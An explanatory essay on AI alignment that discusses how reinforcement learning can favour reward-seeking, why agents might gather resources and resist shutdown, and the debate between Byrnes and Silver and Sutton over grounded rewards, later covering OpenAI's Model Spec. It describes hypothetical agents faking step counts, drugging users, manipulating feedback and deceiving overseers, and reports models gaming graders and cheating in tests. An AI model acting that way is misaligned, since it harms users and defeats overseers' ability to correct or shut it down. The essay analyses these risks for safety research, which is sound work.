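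Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Four of its five confident answers are right, but only one of its five hesitant answers is. If training keeps answers in proportion to their reward, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the covariance between confidence and reward is 0.15 and the average reward is 0.5. The share of confident answers rises by 0.15/0.5, or 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. In the paper's small simulation, a trait similarly became more common when it correlated positively with the rewarded quality and less common when the correlation was negative. But a trait could not spread if none of the model's answers displayed it.

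Thinking about the grader could spread in this way if it leads to higher scores. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If a thousand training attempts are split evenly across ten tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets a hundred attempts of practice. With a thousand tasks, it gets only one. Working out what the grader rewards gets a thousand attempts of practice in both cases.

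*Physics of RL*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if a model starts out less likely to think about reward, enough variety in training can still make that thinking dominant.

This counts against the idea that adding variety can cure goal misgeneralisation, but it doesn't make reward-seeking inevitable. Doing what the user asked also works across many tasks, and scores lower only where the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards the wrong answer in 2% of tasks, a reward-seeking model can score on every task, while a model that does what the user asked can score on 98%. Better graders would reduce this advantage, but as long as any of it remains, more training could favour reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several other goals are plausible for the same reasons, so a test for reward-seeking alone could miss some of them.

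It is less clear whether learning to game rewards makes a model behave badly in general. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which it did, with effects including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. In Anthropic's study, preventing the gaming, adding varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting" each reduced the wider effect. Inoculation prompting presents the gaming as acceptable during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a violation of its instructions.

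### A changing goal and the off switch

A machine whose goals change may still seek resources and try to stay switched on, even if it seems less dangerous than one that protects a single goal forever. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same subgoals, because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost anything. Byrnes gives the example of an AI asked to help its user learn Spanish over the next five years. It could use money to hire tutors, fund research into teaching, or bribe the examiner.

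Goals that change can even make general resources more attractive. Suppose an agent wants to paint today, but tomorrow it is equally likely to want to paint, play chess or garden. It can buy brushes, which will be worth 3 if it wants to paint and nothing otherwise, or save the money, which will be worth 2 whatever it wants. If it were certain to keep painting, it would buy the brushes. Because the chance of that is only one in three, the brushes are worth 1 on average, so it saves the money.

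This assumes that the agent cares today about the goals it will have tomorrow. Other ways of judging the future give it different reasons.

| What the agent cares about | Reason to gather resources | Reason to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever goals it will have in future | Strong, especially for resources with many uses | It can't reach any goal once it is off |
| Its present goal, however far ahead | As far as they help with that goal | Strong, and it also has reason to prevent its goal from changing |
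| Only the present task | Only what the task needs | Only until the task is finished |

The same applies to a curiosity reward. An agent that earns 0.1 per step for learning, with γ at 0.99, can expect a total of 10 if it keeps running and nothing once someone switches it off. It makes no difference whether it is going to study beetles or stars. (An agent rewarded for empowerment has a more direct reason, since its reward is a measure of its own control.)

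Changing the objective during training may not help either. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an online essay, argues that models are more likely to learn mechanisms that are simple and useful at every stage of training. If power is useful at every stage, a tendency to seek it could outlast a more specialised goal. The essay is fairly hopeful that developers can remove this tendency with other kinds of training, such as having the model imitate good examples.

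An agent with a reason to resist shutdown won't always resist. A robot vacuum cleaner that explores new rooms can't work out what its off switch does. A more capable agent may expect resistance to fail or have learned to accept correction. Another possible safeguard, based on the last row of the table, is to give agents short tasks. Byrnes agrees that a goal such as "improve my fitness over the next hour" might reduce the danger, but points out that agents with such goals lose the long-term planning that makes them valuable.

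### Understanding people without caring about them

An agent that learns among people will learn a great deal about what they want, but Byrnes argues that this gives it no reason to want the same things. Suppose it sees Ahmed queue and then get an ice cream. It learns that Ahmed wanted ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it. If the agent already wants ice cream, it may join the queue. Otherwise, it has only learned a fact about Ahmed. A hunter also learns what an animal wants, and uses that knowledge to kill it.

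Most people respond differently because they have innate social drives. They want to fit in, tend to copy people they admire, and usually feel bad when they see someone suffer. Byrnes thinks the brain's reward system produces these drives, but nobody yet knows how. A designer might one day write an intrinsic reward that gives a machine similar drives. Curiosity and self-set goals don't do this, because a machine can learn as much from an experiment that hurts people as from one that doesn't.

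Curiosity gives a machine no reason to keep people happy. The machine might keep them around because they are interesting, but their value to it could fall as it learned to predict them. A reward for increasing people's own empowerment does refer to them, but its designer still has to decide whose options count.

Byrnes acknowledges that language models are an important exception to his argument. They first learn to predict human writing, so when they predict what a kind person would write next, they produce a kind reply. This lets them pick up much of people's considerate behaviour without being rewarded for it. Byrnes accepts that a chatbot's niceness is some evidence that it isn't secretly callous, and worries more about future systems that learn mainly from trial and error.

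### Rewards from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton say they hope to build those systems. Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. They think human data will soon stop producing much progress, and that the next generation of agents will learn mostly from long streams of their own experience.

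Silver and Sutton want rewards to depend on what happens in the world, and they call such rewards grounded. If an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it, the machine can never discover a better recipe that the expert wouldn't recognise as better. If someone bakes the cake and says how it tastes, the reward depends on the result. Other examples of grounded rewards are exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material.

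A single grounded reward would be another fixed goal, so they propose a reward that adapts to the user. Suppose someone asks for help getting fitter. A simple version of the reward would be

r = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ say how much each measurement counts. The agent learns to increase r. A second learning process adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. If the user walks until their knees hurt and complains, the weight on steps goes down. This is similar to the search by Singh, Lewis and Barto for the reward that produced the most fitness, with the user's satisfaction in place of evolutionary fitness.

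The proposal has advantages over a fixed objective. If a recipe is judged by the cake it produces, a confident tone won't earn it a better score. The agent can also adapt when circumstances change, as in a pandemic, and can notice when it is causing distress. Silver and Sutton argue that people could therefore correct a bad reward long before a paperclip-making agent used up the Earth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports regular correction, provided that people check often enough and the machine doesn't interfere. Silver and Sutton add that real-world experiments take time, which may slow any AI that tries to improve itself. They don't promise perfect alignment, and they warn that long periods of independent action would give people fewer chances to step in.

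Byrnes replies that the agent could earn more reward by controlling the measurements. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or force them to exercise and stop them from switching the agent off. Feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Choosing among a hundred signals instead of one doesn't help either if every possible combination leads to dangerous behaviour. Byrnes also expects goal misgeneralisation, so the agent might not even pursue the reward it has.

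Developers already correct reinforcement learning systems by trial and error. They train an agent, switch it off if they don't like what it does, and try again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working and making money until an agent can plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to interfere could prepare for that, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

The two sides differ over how likely an agent is to deceive its users without being noticed. Suppose the agent receives a weekly reward of 6 for honest coaching and 10 for faking the step count, but nothing if the user notices and the developers intervene. If the chance of going unnoticed is p, faking has an expected reward of 10p, which exceeds 6 only when p is above 0.6. With a clumsy agent, p might be 0.1, and Silver and Sutton's corrections would work well. But p might be 0.9 if the agent is much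 better at deception than its users are at detecting it. Corrections could then make the problem harder to see, because they remove the tricks that people notice and leave the others.

Byrnes seems right that the proposal contains nothing to keep p low as agents become more capable. But he shows only that many rewards would be dangerous if an agent maximised them very effectively, not that every combination would be dangerous in practice. He also thinks a safe reward probably exists, though nobody has a plan for finding it.

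Byrnes may have been too confident in ordinary trial and error. In a comment on his essay, he tentatively predicted that AI companies would soon fix o3's dishonesty without any new ideas. More than a year later, the leading models still cheat in tests. This suggests that even noticeable misbehaviour is harder to correct than he expected, though it doesn't mean that the models can plan around their developers. In a later interview, Shapira's *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, Byrnes still expects future systems to be less friendly than today's chatbots.

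### How much to fix in advance

Some researchers want stronger safeguards before anyone deploys agents that keep inventing new goals. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, argue that such agents are especially hard to predict, control and keep aligned because they continually produce new behaviour. Tests before release can cover only the tasks that testers think of, and an open-ended agent may invent others after release. Fixed limits on actions can help, because an agent that isn't allowed to make payments can't make one even for a goal that nobody foresaw, unless it finds a way around the limit.

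Ali Minai's *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that we should base our expectations of general AI on animals and people, the only general intelligences we know. People are never perfectly aligned with one another, so on this view it is unrealistic to demand perfect alignment from machines. That seems reasonable for a machine with roughly human abilities and drives, but it is less reassuring for one that lacks social drives or is too powerful for anyone to restrain.

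The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks perfection is unnecessary, but for a different reason. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that an AI with quite alien motivations can still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter, including those where it could seize power. It wouldn't need values that would produce a good world if pursued without limit. By this standard, the CoinRun agent would be good enough if the coin were always on the right. But it is hard to know which situations a system will meet, especially if it acts for longer and chooses its own goals.

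OpenAI teaches its models values and judgement while setting some firm limits. In October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has five core values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

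Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should consider what someone means and might think on reflection, but not act on its own guess about what they "really" want. If a user is about to send an angry email that they may regret, the model can say so, but the user decides. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check first, then order the cake if the user says they want it despite the earlier instruction. Zvi would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly. Even a model that is faithful to a person may have to choose between what they wanted earlier and what they want now.

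The firm limits address some of the dangers of learned goals. Models must support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down, and must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. Unless told otherwise, they should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if they appear to be in a test. However, Zvi notes that users can now override the rule about controlling side effects.

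Zvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. OpenAI treated the old version's sections telling models to love humanity and be curious as style guidance and removed them, which Zvi considers a mistake. Removing the curiosity section probably has little effect on safety, but a model that cared about people would have a reason to treat them well in situations its instructions didn't cover.

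The Spec is still an external objective, but it is written in ordinary language that the model has to interpret, so it can include an instruction like "minimize harm" without listing every vase in the house. Getting a model to follow it for the right reasons is harder. OpenAI is exploring new training methods for this, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. If graders score how well a model follows the Spec, the model could learn to satisfy them without adopting its values. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Developers could test for this by repeating the promise experiment on a model trained to follow the Spec and checking whether it stays honest when it believes the grader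 no longer rewards honesty.
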